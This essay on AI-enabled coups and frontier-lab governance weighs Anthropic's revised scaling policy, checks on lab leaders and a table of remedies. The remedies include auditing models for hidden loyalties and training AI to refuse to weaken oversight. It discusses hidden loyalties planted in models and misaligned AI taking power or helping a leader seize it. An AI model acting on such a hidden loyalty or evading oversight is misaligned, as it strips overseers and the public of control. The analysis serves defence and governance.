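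Some employees resisted more directly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Eleven days later, the company announced a delay to its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and outsiders can't tell whether the criticism influenced it.

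The argument that automation weakens informal checks is right about employees, whose power is declining but still considerable, but it is weaker about everyone else a lab depends on. A lab with fewer employees still needs chips, electricity and customers, and it may need far more chips than before. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google could cut off a leader who had replaced the entire staff, if they found out in time and wanted to.

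### Promises that become expensive

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, published by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, is the best-known argument against discretion. In one of its examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. If people believe it, nobody builds. But once there are houses, the government's best choice is to protect them, and people foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today is no longer the best choice when it has to be carried out. It can happen even to a wise and well-meaning government, which is why Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that officials couldn't easily change.

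A lab's promise to pause has the same weakness. Suppose the promise immediately brings the lab benefits worth 10, because it attracts careful researchers and reassures the public. There is a 20% chance that the promise will later require a pause, which would lose the lab 30. The expected loss is only 6, so a sincere leader makes the promise. If the lab does have to pause, it already has the 10 and would still lose 30 by pausing. The leader will keep the promise only if breaking it would do at least 30 worth of damage to the lab's reputation, or if somebody can enforce it. Reputation may also matter less to a leader who believes that the next year or two will settle who controls AI.

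In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that dropped this commitment. Its staff began using Mythos the same day, though there is no evidence that one caused the other.

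Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the new version. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most quick tests, but a long laboratory trial was inconclusive. Such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. Governments had also moved more slowly than the company hoped. Some safeguards it might need later, including security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, looked impossible for one company to achieve.

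The company mainly argued that if a careful lab pauses while others carry on, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

These reasons are mostly about things Anthropic learned after 2023, so the change isn't purely time inconsistency. A company that never updated its rules would be foolish. Anthropic also deserves credit for rejecting the easier option of keeping the promise but defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could always comply.

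But competition was not new. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and supported the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He admits that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it couldn't later abandon. A commenter on his post objected that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

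Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had required a pause. The company says that the situation it feared, in which it stops while others go on, "has not yet arisen". Whatever the company's motives, the episode is good evidence that outsiders shouldn't rely on a promise that a lab can withdraw.

### What replaced the promise

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors that have all shown strong safety measures. This is sensible, because these are the cases in which Anthropic gives up the least by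 being cautious. But these commitments offer no protection in a close race, and Anthropic was in one for most of 2026.

One addition is an improvement because it requires more people to agree when Anthropic is most tempted to proceed. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, approve a Risk Report and the plans that depend on it. But if the company relies heavily on the argument that other labs would create much of the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

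The policy is voluntary, though, and the same officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret it. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, even without the trust's consent. Anthropic published four more versions between April and July. One strengthened the trust, which can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

Anthropic has also shown that a lab can be cautious without a binding promise. It met one of its new nonbinding goals, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On November 30, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, to leave time for better security and alignment. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That is evidence against the idea that investors will always punish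 a lab for slowing down.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, not in training. The difference matters for coups because a lab that finishes a model but doesn't release it gives its leaders exclusive access for longer.

Amodei also wants a law requiring labs to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, which is much shorter than the wait Amodei thinks every lab should observe.

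### Leaders on their own power

Some lab leaders have warned against trusting lab leaders. In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. Five months later the board fired him, and he was back within days. He may have been sincere in June, but his ability to survive a dismissal depended on staff and investors, and a promise from him to respect the board wouldn't have bound them.

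In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power and placed AI companies just after authoritarian governments, as "the next tier of risk". His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), were that the companies control large data centers, know best how to use their models, and have daily contact with huge numbers of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He concluded that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny".

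It isn't in a chief executive's interest to give this warning, so it is better evidence than the same warning from a critic. Yet ten months later Anthropic's founders took 50.1% of the general votes in their company. Amodei may think that he and his colleagues are safer than the alternatives, but most leaders would think the same of themselves, so their opinion can't settle the matter.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is another promise that Anthropic would have to keep when it had the most to lose by doing so. As Amodei says, Anthropic has given up revenue for safety before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times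 it doesn't.

### A slower lab may lose to a worse one

Defenders of discretion have three good answers to this scenario. The most common is that a lab constrained by checks on its leader may fall behind a less scrupulous one. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and a public that distrusts him might still prefer him to an authoritarian state.

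This is a strong reason to avoid checks that take months. But while a large lead gives a lab room to be careful, as Anthropic acknowledges in its policy, it also makes it easier for the lab's leader to seize power, because nobody else would have AI good enough to find a hidden loyalty or resist an attack. Anyone who wants a responsible lab to win by a wide margin should therefore want its leader under firmer control before that happens, because preventing someone else from taking power would otherwise leave the public relying on that leader's restraint.

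### A government could take over the checks

Another answer is that oversight creates new risks. Overseers can leak, although a dozen of them add little risk to a secret that hundreds of people already know. The greater worry is that a government could use its oversight of a lab to take control of it. *AI-Enabled Coups* supports this concern, since the plotter in several of its examples is a president or other head of state. A government that can demand access to a lab's models could use them for surveillance or hacking, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how hard officials may push.

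For this reason Davidson and colleagues oppose putting all frontier development into one national project unless it's necessary to reduce other risks. They want oversight by several bodies, including legislators from all the major parties. A law could limit regulators to vetoing deployments. They could then delay something useful, but couldn't order the lab to build a weapon.

Leaving everything to one executive doesn't solve the problem, because others would also have reason to try to control that person. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that governments, corporations and political factions will increasingly target frontier labs. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a hacker who impersonated one of a lab's few trusted leaders could misuse its AI just as well as the leader could.

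### Misaligned AI may come first

Many researchers worry more about AI taking power than about a person using AI to take it. Paul Christiano, for example, thinks an AI takeover could come within a year. If he is right, a lab should perhaps spend its limited time on alignment and let a trusted leader move fast.

Much of the work to prevent AI misalignment also helps prevent a human coup. An audit that looks for hidden objectives can find them whether a person planted them or they arose by accident in training. A misaligned AI might also help a leader stage a coup and then take over from the leader. But success at alignment could make a human coup easier, because someone like Reeves needs an AI that reliably does what its developer wants. As fear of misaligned AI falls, it becomes more important to ask whose instructions the AI will follow.

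The two concerns, misaligned AI and a seizure of power, conflict over centralization. A single project could reduce racing and better protect its models from theft, and both would help against misaligned AI. But it would also remove the rivals who could check its work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and don't claim to resolve it. Someone who thinks misalignment is by far the greater danger could reasonably accept a single project, but that project would need the strongest internal checks.

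### Which remedies would slow an emergency decision?

None of the main recommended precautions would delay an order to shut a model down, but they differ in how long they might hold up an urgent release or repair. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Delay to an urgent release or repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log how everyone, including executives, uses the models | None | The leader may control who reads the logs |
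| Keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places | None | It reveals later tampering, but not a loyalty added during training |
| Train AI to refuse to hide loyalties or weaken oversight | Usually none | Whoever controls training could remove the refusal |
| Require several people to approve the use of a model without safeguards | Minutes or hours | The leader may choose those people |
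| Have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties | Days or weeks | Auditors need deep access and good AI of their own |
| Give a government a veto over the most dangerous projects | Weeks or months | Officials may want the power for themselves |

The first four would barely affect a leader's ability to respond to a crisis, so the argument from speed is no reason to reject them. The last two take time, but a lab usually knows in advance that a new model is coming and can start the audit during training. In an emergency, a lab could let two people waive an audit for a few days if the system automatically notified the board.

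If AI replaces employees, training it to refuse and report abuses could preserve some of the check that staff now provide. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company's AI shouldn't help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders, and that it should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Abuse can be hard to tell from ordinary work, since researchers sometimes deliberately plant a hidden loyalty in a model to test whether auditors can find it. Davidson and colleagues propose allowing such work by default, logging it and later checking it against the person's duties, which would take researchers very little time.

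They admit that their precautions could reduce productivity and that a determined leader could remove many of them. They hope to stop opportunists, who would seize power only if it were easy. That seems a reasonable aim, because a leader who first has to dismiss the auditors, rewrite the access rules and retrain the AI gives other people several chances to notice.

Anthropic has accepted part of this in principle. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that once AI can automate research, labs will probably need controls that prevent insiders "up to and including the company’s CEO" from getting around the rules on using models. But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior, including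 by human insiders.

The policy also lets employees report violations anonymously. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must be able to receive it. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. Adding one would take a single sentence and wouldn't delay any decision.
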